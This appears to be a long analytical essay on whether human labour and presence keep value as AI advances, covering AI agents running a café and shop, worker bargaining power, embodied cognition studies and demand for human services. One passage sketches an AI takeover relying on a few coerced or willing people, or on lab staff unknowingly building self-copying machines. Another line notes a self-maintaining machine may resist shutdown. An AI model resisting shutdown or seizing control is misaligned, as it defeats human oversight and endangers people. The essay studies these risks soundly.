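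The AI safety company Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of real businesses with human staff. The agent running the company's café in Stockholm advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers (Fortune, 2026). At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so the experiment doesn't show how staff would fare without a company responsible for them.

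Andon Labs gave Luna, an AI store manager, $100,000 and told it to make a profit. It hadn't done so by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Two doctors who visited in June found Luna offline, and the employee on duty couldn't sell them anything because nobody had authorised staff to take payments. The doctors spent about two weeks buying two mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

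Luna also kept an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its records for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

The Stockholm café has had similar trouble. Its agent, Mona, sends the baristas instructions through Slack. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in about a month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to stop selling sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona lost track of old orders once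 they no longer fit within the text the model could handle at one time. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in.

The case for AI-directed labour assumes that machines can plan well and cheaply. The staff in these businesses were willing and able to work, but poor planning held them up. Mona and Luna are early agents with poor memories, though, and a superintelligence would presumably remember details such as the bread. Mona's running costs would also matter much less in a busy café.

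### Whether people could refuse

AI systems depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair cooling equipment. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, guesses in the debate with Lee that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. An AI that would stop working without these people has a reason to keep them alive, but that reason doesn't extend to keeping anyone else alive or to treating its workers well. The conquered Portuguese in the trade example were also useful, but their usefulness gave them no say in what they received.

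An AI's dependence on human workers gives them power only if enough of them can refuse at the same time. Suppose an AI needs 10 million workers, and three billion people could do the work with a camera and an earpiece. A boycott would succeed only if about 99.7 percent of them joined it. If the AI instead needed 40,000 people to run chip factories, and only 50,000 knew how, it would be enough for just over a fifth of them to refuse. When instructions from an AI replace training, more people can do the work, so a larger share of them must join a boycott for it to succeed. AI-directed labour can therefore increase demand for human bodies while weakening workers' bargaining power.

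Some knowledge may be hard to convey through an earpiece. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact, because so much of what the workers know is unwritten. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. If she is right, specialists would have less power to refuse to help AI systems as they taught those systems their jobs.

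Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with a society in which an AI made all the important decisions and told them what to do through earpieces. The rush to join RentAHuman suggests that many people would accept an AI's orders for small errands, although registering is free and involves no commitment. The site also makes it difficult to boycott AI agents. Its data listed the requester as human in 300 of the 303 February listings, including all 99 that came through software channels, so workers couldn't have told which jobs to refuse.

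A refusal to work also has to disrupt AI systems before hardship forces the strikers to give up. If workers at chip factories went on strike, the chips already in data centres would keep working for years. A strike at power stations would stop AI systems much sooner, but hospitals, water pumps and the strikers' own homes need the same electricity.

At present, anyone who refuses an AI system's instructions is bargaining with the people who own or operate it. Binder worries about this kind of relationship between citizens and their governments. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Rulers funded by oil revenue can often ignore their people, and Binder fears that automated industry and armies would allow any government to do the same. Voting and courts might still restrain such a government, but citizens could no longer back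 up their demands by withholding work.

### Self-sufficient AI

Any bargaining power people have because machines depend on them ends when machines can maintain themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence. A self-sufficient AI population could survive and keep growing without humans. If a plague killed everyone, the machines could still run the power plants, mine quartz, turn it into chips and repair the robots doing this work.

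In January 2026 Cotra thought this could plausibly happen within five to ten years. In the debate with Lee, she puts the chance that it happens within ten years above 50 percent. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10 percent, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Lee expects that even if AI became clever enough within ten years, it would have too few good robots to operate. Cotra replies that it might have many, because factories already make humanoids by the thousand and output is growing. She thinks software limits robots more than hardware does.

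People could lose most of their power before machines became fully self-sufficient. Cotra argues that it matters a great deal whether AI systems need a million people, 10,000 or 1,000. Once they need only a few thousand, an AI trying to take over could rely on a small group of people who helped willingly or were forced to. She would like someone to map every step of AI production, count the people needed and track how that number falls.

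Lee doubts that the number would ever be that small for long. As long as robots can't do everything, he thinks, AI systems will need far more than thousands of people to work in mines, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world. If they needed only a thousand people, they could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. On this view, machines would need very many people until shortly before they needed none, so refusal could remain a serious threat for much longer.

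Cotra also describes a route that avoids mass-producing robots. A superintelligence in a data centre might direct people and robots in a laboratory to develop tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. Lee expects such technology to take decades. If it came sooner, a few laboratory staff following instructions might end the machines' need for millions of workers, perhaps without knowing what they were helping to build.

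## Whether thinking needs a body

According to theories of embodied cognition, thinking depends on the body. If so, a program running in a data centre might never out-think people, however much compute it had. Most of the arguments so far assume that machines will out-think people, and are about what human hands would then be worth.

### Three claims about body and mind

In his textbook *Embodied Cognition*, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro separates three claims that often travel together under that name.

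*Conceptualisation* is the claim that a creature's body shapes which concepts it can form. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson ask what "up" could mean to a ball-shaped creature floating far from any source of gravity. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch make a similar argument about colour in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), denying that colours exist independently of the creatures that see them. Most people's eyes have three kinds of colour-sensing cell and pigeons' have at least four, so pigeons may divide the same light into colours for which people have no concept.

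*Replacement* is the claim that a body's interaction with its surroundings can produce behavior that many scientists attribute to inner representations, such as mental maps. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for this by building robots. A typical robot of the 1980s used camera images to build a model of the room, planned a path through the model and only then moved. Brooks's six-legged robot Genghis had no such model, in keeping with his slogan that the world is its own best model. Its legs followed simple rules, such as swinging forward whenever they were off the ground, and the rules together produced walking.

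*Constitution* is the claim that the body is part of the mind, rather than just a source of information for it. Maurice Merleau-Ponty gives an example that fits this claim in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). Many people can type without being able to say where each letter is on the keyboard. He concludes that their knowledge of the keyboard is in their hands. (Andy Clark extends the claim to tools such as notebooks.)

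Hubert Dreyfus used Merleau-Ponty's ideas to criticise AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI programs then worked by applying explicit rules to stored facts. Dreyfus argued that the rules would never be complete, because human understanding rests on bodily know-how that people can't put into words. For example, he argued that a programmer could never list everything a person draws on to recognise a chair, including a sense of how bodies bend and grow tired, and of what people do at tables.

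Programs built from hand-written rules largely failed in the way Dreyfus predicted. But language models learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) suggests that training on huge amounts of text may give these models much of the background that Dreyfus thought a machine without a body would lack.

### What a human advantage would require

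A theory of embodied cognition can be true without giving humans any advantage. For humans to stay ahead of machines at thinking, all of the following would have to hold:

- High-level thought, such as planning, science and mathematics, needs a body.
- Machines' lack of a human body shows in their performance.
- A robot body or simulated experience can't make up for it.

If high-level thought doesn't need a body, bodies give people no advantage in the kinds of thinking that matter most. If lacking a body doesn't hurt machines' performance, they may think differently from people or have a poorer inner life, but they can still do everything people do. If thought does need a body but a robot body is good enough, engineers can supply one.

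The founding arguments that thinking needs a body don't show that humans have an advantage over machines. Brooks's evidence that bodies matter came from a robot, so his argument allows for machines with bodies. The argument from colour applies to every kind of body, so a machine with infrared cameras might form concepts that people lack. Conceptualisation therefore suggests that people and machines will each have some concepts the other doesn't, but not that people's will be more useful.

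### Whether people think with their bodies

Much of the experimental evidence for embodied cognition concerns language. In 2002, the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported the action-sentence compatibility effect. Their participants read sentences such as "Art handed you the pen" or "You handed Art the pen", and moved a hand towards or away from themselves to indicate that a sentence made sense. They responded faster when the hand moved in the direction the sentence described. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, or nearly 9 percent of the average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds. This seemed to show that people understand a sentence about an action partly by rehearsing the action.

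Eighteen laboratories later tried to reproduce the effect, and both Glenberg and Kaschak took part. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 1,278 people. Before collecting data, the team agreed to treat any effect below 2.5 percent as negligible. No laboratory found a reliable effect. When native English speakers heard a sentence about something moving towards them, they took 1,928 milliseconds on average to start moving their hand towards themselves and 1,929 to start moving it away.

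Morey and colleagues warn against concluding too much from this result. They tested one version of one experiment, and brain scans still show activity in movement areas when people process language. But even a reliable effect would have shown only that people use these areas when they understand a sentence, not that they need them to understand it.

People born without hands provide a better test of whether thinking needs a body, because they can't silently rehearse hand movements they have never made. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) compared eight people born with missing or only partly formed arms with 27 people with typical arms. The participants watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar, in clips that grew longer step by step. Those born without typical arms recognised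 the actions after a median of 4.3 steps, compared with 4.7 for the others, so they needed no more information.

People without typical arms did worse at recognising arm actions in a second experiment, where the actor appeared only as 12 dots of light on the head and main joints. Typical participants named a median of 14 out of 20 arm actions, but the seven people who had legs and lacked typical arms named only 10. The same seven did about as well as everyone else on leg actions. Both groups recognised nearly all 20 arm actions in ordinary video, so the actions themselves weren't too difficult.

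Because of this result, Vannuscorps and Caramazza revised their earlier view that sight alone is enough to recognise actions even in extreme conditions. They now suggest that people normally recognise actions by sight and fall back on silent imitation when sight is not enough, perhaps because imitating a movement keeps it in mind for longer. The group was small and varied, and one member had working hands close to the shoulders and so had experience of moving fingers.

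Other studies also give mixed results. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, found that people born with one hand made more errors than amputees or two-handed people in a task that involves telling left hands from right. But *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions efficiently, although they can't imitate them. In these experiments, having a body part helps people perceive that part in others, mainly when the task is hard, which is far from showing that a physicist needs a body to do physics.

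### Whether high-level thought needs a body

All these participants had bodies of some kind, so the experiments can't show whether a mind could do without one. Chalmers explores this question by imagining a "pure thinker", which can think but has no mental images and has never been able to sense anything, including its own body. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar "floating man", who comes into existence fully formed in mid-air, unable to see, with his limbs held apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure that he existed.

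Chalmers argues that people can coherently imagine a pure thinker proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and that what people can coherently imagine is possible unless something rules it out. He then considers theories that might rule it out and finds the same weakness in each: some thinking plausibly consists partly of bodily processes, but a pure thinker is impossible only if all thinking does, which is hard to believe of arithmetic.

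A pure thinker could think about numbers, causes, laws of nature and itself, but it couldn't fully grasp what "red", "loud" or "painful" mean, or what dancing is. If it could also exchange written messages, it could learn about water or Barack Obama much as people learn about politicians from newspapers, but its grasp of red would still be second-hand.

Being able to imagine something is weak evidence that anyone can build it, and Chalmers says his arguments are far from conclusive. He also thinks a human born without any senses would very probably never learn to think. But that may be because of how human brains develop. A machine can start with knowledge that a child has to acquire through its senses.

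The mathematics of 2026 is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on imagination. The AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had no bodies and had never felt the moving water and air that the equations describe. Claude also solved practical problems about a body it didn't have when it programmed a robot dog faster than the human teams.

Whether these systems really think doesn't matter for the question of advantage. Chalmers uses the word "schminking" for a process that looks like thinking in every respect but lacks some hidden ingredient that human thinking has. A proof is equally correct whether thinking or schminking produced it.

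A stronger reply is that the models borrowed their understanding from people with bodies. They learned from human writing, and if Lakoff and Johnson are right, that writing is full of ideas that began in bodily experience. Perhaps nobody would have had the idea of a smooth flow without having seen or felt one. That would mean bodies were needed at some point in the history of mathematics, but a machine can inherit the results without having one. Bodies would keep humans ahead only if new discoveries depended on new bodily experience, and the results of 2026 suggest that many don't.

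High-level thought in general therefore doesn't require the thinker to have a body. Mathematics is the easiest case for this conclusion, since Chalmers expects a pure thinker to be good at it. Designing a comfortable chair or judging whether a patient is in pain might still require a body, and proofs about prime numbers or fluids aren't evidence about whether they do.

### What people born blind know about appearance

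If a lack of bodily experience limits what a mind can do, people who lack one of the senses should show the effects. John Locke thought that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but might take "yellow" to mean a texture. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and colleagues have tested ideas like this.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into groups of animals that look alike. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the blind and sighted participants' groupings matched at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for skin texture and 0.35 for colour.

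The low figure for colour is surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance by memorising descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. This doesn't work for colour, because closely related animals often have different colours.

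A later study from the same laboratory found that people born blind know, just as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). They can also make such inferences about new objects. Barratt writes in a research digest for the British Psychological Society that this knowledge almost certainly comes from language. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from early life also think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

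Blind and sighted people may rely on different parts of the brain for similar knowledge. The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-scanning study in which people compared colour words. The similarity of the colours showed up in visual areas of sighted people's brains, but in language-related areas of blind people's. However, *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found no sign that even sighted people relied on visual areas for words such as "flash" and "sparkle".

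The remaining gaps between blind and sighted people are mostly in the details. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. So a missing sense does affect performance, at least on questions that language rarely answers.

Language models show a similar pattern. Chalmers cites studies in which models trained only on text arranged colours and directions in nearly the same way as models that had also learned from images. The text-only version of GPT-4 (2023) did about as well on law exams and similar tests as the version that could process images. Chalmers expects that translating a powerful model's images into text would lose very little if the text contained all the same information. In practice, text rarely contains all of it.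 Some blind participants did not know that bears are bigger than cows, because people had not written it down often enough.

### The case from neuroscience

The best current evidence that machines lack something concerns human movement, and comes from a team led from the University of Southern California, whose work McNulty describes and whose paper appeared in *Neuron* in April 2026. An earlier version of the paper, *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), examines models that process images as well as text, using the same kind of dot figures as Vannuscorps and Caramazza. People readily see a human body in the dots, but Google's model Gemini 2.0 took them for a constellation. Later versions recognised the body, but when the researchers tilted the picture by 20 degrees, even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newest models at the time, failed to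 recognise it.

*Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test by most of the same researchers. Six models saw moving dots representing 228 actions and interactions, such as boxing or shaking hands, and chose one of three descriptions for each. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The models averaged between 26 and 48 percent, depending on the model and the type of question, while two people scored about 93 percent.

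Two people are a very small comparison group, and each model received only eight consecutive frames, each 128 pixels wide. If the videos ran at 30 frames a second, those frames cover about a quarter of a second of movement, whereas Vannuscorps and Caramazza's participants watched for five seconds. Kadambi and colleagues accept that the frames may have contained too little information.

A lack of bodily experience doesn't easily explain some of the models' failures. People who had never had typical arms still named about half of the arm actions from dots alone, without options to choose from. They had other experience of moving, but the comparison suggests that much of the models' trouble came from how they processed video.

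Other tests point to a wider weakness. *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 53 models could produce animated dot figures, and more than 90 percent couldn't make even a basic human one. Kadambi and colleagues list several tests of how well models act in or understand physical surroundings. In one, the best model completed 25 percent of the tasks, while people completed 97 percent. In another, using first-person video, the best general model scored about 50 percent and people scored 95 percent. Models designed for embodied tasks scored only 21 to 35 percent on the same test. If a lack of embodied training were the main problem, those models should have scored higher than the general one.

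Whether the newest models share these failures is unclear. GPT-4o, from 2024, performed best in both of those tests, and the newest models in the dot test were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025. Robot control has improved greatly since then, as Astra's success at handling objects shows. But the Claude models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested in 2026 still misread simulated rooms, so some trouble with physical surroundings has persisted beyond the 2025 models.

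Kadambi and colleagues expect more training and better designs to fix limitations of this kind. The models' failures are therefore evidence that the lack of a body, or something that goes with it, affected how the models of 2025 perceived movement, but they are weaker evidence about machines in general.

### Whether a robot body would be enough

*Position*, an article calling for embodied AI (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024), describes the classic experiment on learning through movement. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens on a carousel that one kitten could move and the other could only ride. Both saw the same things, but only the kitten that controlled the movement developed normal vision.

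The kittens show that having a body isn't enough, since the passenger had one too but couldn't control what it saw. A robot that steers itself has that control, so the experiment is a reason to let machines move around while they learn. It doesn't suggest that only animals can benefit. Paolo and colleagues go further and count as embodied anything that senses, acts on and learns from its surroundings, including a router that adapts to the traffic on a telephone network. Chalmers says researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt what text-only models have learned to the task of controlling a body, with only brief extra training.

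If anything about the human body is hard to replace, it is more likely to be the way the body monitors itself than the way it interacts with the world. Kadambi and colleagues call these *internal embodiment* and *external embodiment*. In people, internal embodiment includes sensing hunger, temperature and tiredness. They argue that signals from inside the body are a special kind of information because a person can die if their temperature or blood sugar leaves a narrow range. Survival doesn't usually depend on a camera image in this way. Internal signals also influence memory, emotion and empathy.

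One argument that thinking needs a body uses the example of a dinner guest who asks where the salt is. A person hears a request, senses where their own body is in relation to the salt, and plans how to reach for it and pass it. A language model, on this account, only works out a likely answer. The example is not very convincing, because a language model can easily explain that the guest wants someone to pass the salt, even though it would need a robot arm to do so itself.

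As a remedy, the team proposes giving machines internal states of their own. An AI system might have simulated energy and temperature levels that it had to keep stable, even when this interfered with its task. Tests could measure whether it stopped to rest or look for food at sensible times. Kadambi tells McNulty that today's systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives", and the team thinks adding them would make AI more cautious and considerate.

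Some evidence suggests that artificial internal states can serve the same purpose as bodily ones. Kadambi and colleagues cite experiments in which simple simulated agents helped each other only when their internal states were linked, so that one agent's shortage also affected the other. Those agents are far simpler than a language model. A drive for self-maintenance could also have drawbacks, because a machine that protects its own energy supply may have a reason to resist being switched off.

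If a falling energy level makes a machine plan ahead, take fewer risks and ask for help, it affects the machine's decisions much as hunger affects a person's. The machine may not feel hunger, but feeling is a separate question from thinking. A critic who objects that simulated hunger isn't real would need to show that living tissue improves decisions in some way that no artificial state could. *What General Intelligence Requires*, with its emphasis on metabolic energy use, comes closest to this position, but a robot with a battery also has to budget its energy.

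### Better machines or a human advantage

The *Neuron* team is arguing for a way to improve AI. According to McNulty, the researchers say embodied AI doesn't need to copy human neurobiology, only to better simulate what internal states do for people. One of them works at Google DeepMind, which builds both language models and robots. If the researchers are right, developers have a reason to give machines bodies and internal states, and people will keep their lead in this kind of thinking only until the developers succeed.

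To find evidence of a lasting human advantage, engineers would have to build a robot with good senses, years of experience and internal states to regulate, and find that it still failed at some kind of thinking that people manage easily, however much more training it had. The failures of 2025 don't provide this evidence, because they came from models that saw a few small pictures.

If thinking needs a living human body, no machine will become superintelligent, because a machine that couldn't recognise a walking person or understand a dinner guest would fall short of the definition. People would keep their lead over machines, but that would not quite be an advantage over a superintelligence, because none would exist.

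## The value people place on human presence

A robot that matched the human body in every function could change the valve, and it might think as well as any person, but it still wouldn't be a person. If parents want a human to teach their child, no machine can satisfy that preference, however well it teaches. The argument from human presence therefore passes the equal-robot test by definition. It remains unclear how many buyers have such preferences and how much they would pay to satisfy them.

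The larger that payment is, the more a person can earn. In the earlier example, the robot's cost capped a person's pay at $5.10 an hour. A buyer who would pay an extra $20 an hour to have a human do the work raises the cap to $25.10. Even if the robot were free, the person could earn up to $20 an hour. If the robot does better work, the cap falls by whatever the buyer thinks the difference is worth.

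### Imas's argument

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), argues that this extra payment could support much of the future job market. He starts from commodities, products whose value doesn't depend on who made them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Automation makes commodities cheap.
2. Lower prices leave people with more money to spend.
3. As people get richer, they buy different things, and don't simply buy more of what they already had.
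4. Many of the things they turn to are valuable partly because a human provides them. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts.
5. Automating these services would destroy part of their value, so spending and jobs move towards them.

Suppose a household spends $45,000 a year on things machines can make and $5,000 on human services. If automation cuts the price of the machine-made things by 90 percent, the same purchases cost $4,500, and the household has $40,500 left over. If it spends half of that on human services, their share of its budget rises from a tenth to about half. If it spends all $40,500 on new machine-made products, the share stays at a tenth. The example assumes that the household still has $50,000, which it may not if its members have lost their jobs to automation.

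Imas has good evidence that spending shifts as people get richer. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now, although Americans eat at least as much. He cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices explain about a quarter. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

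The fourth step is harder to establish. The history of farming doesn't show that spending shifts towards human contact, because farm workers' grandchildren moved into factories and offices, where most customers never met them. Imas also points to Starbucks, which cut back on automation and hired more baristas after deciding that customers valued hospitality, but the company credited ceramic cups and comfortable seats too.

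### Shirts, prints and exclusivity

Imas argues that rivalry would lead richer people to want human-made things in particular. People want what others want, he says, and want it more when the others can't have it. Unlike hunger, rivalry has no natural limit, so spending on exclusive things can keep growing.

*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) used real money to test whether people offer more for something when others are denied the chance to buy it. In the first experiment, 118 people could buy a T-shirt made only for the study. In some sessions, the experimenter rolled a die to decide who would lose that chance. The median offer was $2.50 when everyone could take part and $5 among those who remained after others were excluded. In a second experiment, 274 people bid for the shirt in groups, and random exclusion again raised bids. Excluding the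 people who wanted the shirt least had much less effect.

In a third experiment, 446 people made offers for a print of a painting. Participants who knew the others wanted it at least as much as they did offered 68 cents more when three people might lose their chance than when only one might. Those who knew the others wanted it less didn't raise their offers. In the fourth experiment, 100 people said what they would pay for the print with and without a rule that would randomly exclude 40 of them. The rule raised the median from $4 to $6, a 50% increase, although Imas's essay describes it as nearly doubling.

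These experiments are good evidence that people pay for exclusivity, but none of them varied whether a human had made the shirt or the print. For that comparison, Imas relies on newer work with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid on art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print and 21 percent to the value of an AI-generated one. Imas attributes the difference to buyers expecting anything an AI made to be reproducible, whatever the seller promises.

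The essay gives no sample size for this study, and Imas has described the result in two quite different ways. In one, an AI print gains half as much from being unique as a human one does. In the other, from a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the number of copies made no difference to the price of the AI print. It is also unclear how far rivalry extends beyond art. A patient, for example, doesn't usually value a nurse more because the person in the next bed can't have one.

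### Three things a buyer may want

Buyers who say they want a human may want a human author, a human mind attending to them, or a human body in the room. Only the last strictly requires having a body. If a human mind could survive without one, it could still write a novel or answer letters from someone in distress.

| | Human author | Human attention | Human body in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade pottery | Yes | No | No |
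| Therapy by video | No | Yes | No |
| Live music | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Nursing | No | Yes | For part of the work |

Someone who buys a handmade pot doesn't get the potter's attention or company, since the potter may have died long before the sale. Although the potter needed hands to make the pot, a buyer who would be equally happy with one that a human designed and a robot shaped doesn't care about the hands. A buyer who wants the potter's thumbprints in the clay does care that human hands shaped it, but only as part of the pot's history.

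Therapy clients pay for someone to listen and understand, so a therapist can work by video from another continent. Concertgoers, by contrast, pay mainly to be in the same place as the players and the rest of the audience, since a recording has the same human authors. The players rarely have any particular listener in mind.

Patients don't need a human nurse to record their temperature, but when they are frightened they may want a person's attention and a hand to hold. In the conversation with Patel, Imas says machines might do nearly all of a doctor's work while patients still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis and offer support. He would count that whole job as relational, so he thinks ballerinas and other performers are a misleading example of the relational sector.

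### Paying for a human author

Surveys suggest that people value human authorship highly. *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports a survey in which 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for an AI-generated equivalent. Experiments with real payments give much weaker evidence of this preference.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story that ChatGPT had written, labelled as either human or AI work, and asked how much money and effort they would spend to read the rest. The researchers wrote in Stuff (2025) that people claim to prefer human stories, but most invest the same time and money whichever label they see.

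Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, built a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Human designers improved a basic game by instructing an AI coding agent over three rounds, and could test each version. For the competing games, a language model wrote a single set of instructions, and the same agent carried them out. In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game instead of the basic one, but only 37 cents for a human-designed game. Games by professionals from creative industries did better than those by amateurs, but worse than the AI's.

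Telling buyers who had designed each game barely changed the AI's advantage. Across the studies, the AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more than the humans' when buyers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the humans' games either. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateur designers had predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more.

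This is the most direct test so far of whether buyers will pay for a human author, and the result went against Imas. But the test was narrow, because buyers played each game for about a minute, never met the designer and knew that an AI had written the code for every game. The games also weren't unique objects. Imas says people paid much more for the human-made version in the print experiment, where the object was unique. Music may be different again, since ProMarket describes three studies in which listeners preferred AI music until they learned that it was AI.

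Evidence from an online art market supports the same conclusion as the evidence from games. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied a marketplace that let AI-generated art compete with images made by people, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. According to a summary in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), AI can expand such a market and improve quality, but it substantially crowded out work made without AI. The remaining human work moved into niches. Many buyers of online images probably want only to illustrate a page and have no interest in the artist, so this market was likely to be among the first to change.

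### Paying for attention

People seem to care whether a human mind is attending to them. In experiments by Rubin and colleagues in 2025, participants received empathetic replies written by an AI but randomly labeled as coming from a human or an AI. They rated the replies as more empathetic when the label said "human", but gave those replies lower ratings if they suspected that an AI had edited them. Since an AI had written all the replies, the differences must have come from what people believed about the author.

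*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes that experiment and adds four in which the labels were true. In the first of these, 152 people imagined painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they chose whether to receive a reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI". They chose the human deck more often, but when they chose the AI deck, they rated the replies as better and thought more effort had gone into them. The pattern held when some of the human replies came from trained crisis responders, and the last experiment used situations from participants' own lives.

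People who see a therapist by video may prefer a human even when a machine writes better replies. But both decks in the experiments were free, so the results don't show whether anyone would pay $100 an hour for a human therapist. The machine's better wording may also make up for the disadvantage of being labeled as AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites a study in which people felt equally heard by humans and AI when both were accurately labeled.

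These participants only read text on a screen, so whatever they valued in the human replies, it wasn't physical presence.

### Touch

Studies of touch provide better evidence about bodies. *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis* (Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 137 studies that compared people who received touch, such as massage, with people who didn't. The table shows the average benefit for adults in standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect.

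| Who or what did the touching | Physical health | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| An object or robot | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Touch from objects and robots helped people physically about as much as human touch did, but gave only about three-fifths of the mental benefit. This suggests that in nursing, machines could take over touch meant to lower blood pressure or improve mobility sooner than touch meant to calm someone.

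The comparison has weaknesses. Most studies tested only human touch or only an object, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Only about 14 of the 85 adult studies involved objects or robots, and all the research dates from before October 2022. Participants also knew what was touching them, so their expectations may have influenced the results.

That last weakness matters for the equal-robot test. If people benefit more from human touch because skin is warm and soft, a robot with good artificial skin could catch up. But if the benefit comes from knowing a person is there, the robot could catch up only by deceiving them. Packheiser and colleagues found that human touch had a larger mental benefit when it involved direct skin contact, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, so the trials leave both explanations open.

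Adults benefited about as much from a health professional's touch (0.50) as from that of a partner, relative or friend (0.51). This is encouraging for people who provide touch for a living, because it suggests that the benefit to adults doesn't have to come from a loved one. Newborns, however, gained more from a parent's touch (0.69) than from a stranger's (0.39).

### Time from a finite life

Wei suggests that human attention matters, even when a machine's reply is as good, because the person is giving up part of a finite life. A teacher who spends an hour with a struggling pupil has one hour less for everything else. An AI tutor can help a million pupils at once, so its attention doesn't show that any of them matters to it.

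Expense alone can't explain the value people place on human presence. If compute is as scarce as Smith hopes, an hour of a powerful AI's time could cost thousands of dollars, but a pupil who received it would probably feel lucky rather than cared for. People seem to value the fact that someone willingly makes a sacrifice for them, and whether a machine could do so depends partly on whether it can feel anything. Mortality makes a teacher's sacrifice greater but isn't essential to it, because an immortal teacher who could always do other things later would still have chosen this pupil over them today.

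Wei's point applies better to time given freely than to time that is sold, because a paid companion also spends hours of a finite life but spends them on whoever pays. Clients may still value those hours, especially if the companion seems to care more than the job requires. But the more a job consists of selling attention, the weaker that attention is as evidence of care. Wenger and colleagues' result also complicates Wei's point, because people saw more effort in the replies that had taken nobody any time. The sacrifice can only matter to a recipient who knows or believes that it happened.

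### Fake labels and real bodies

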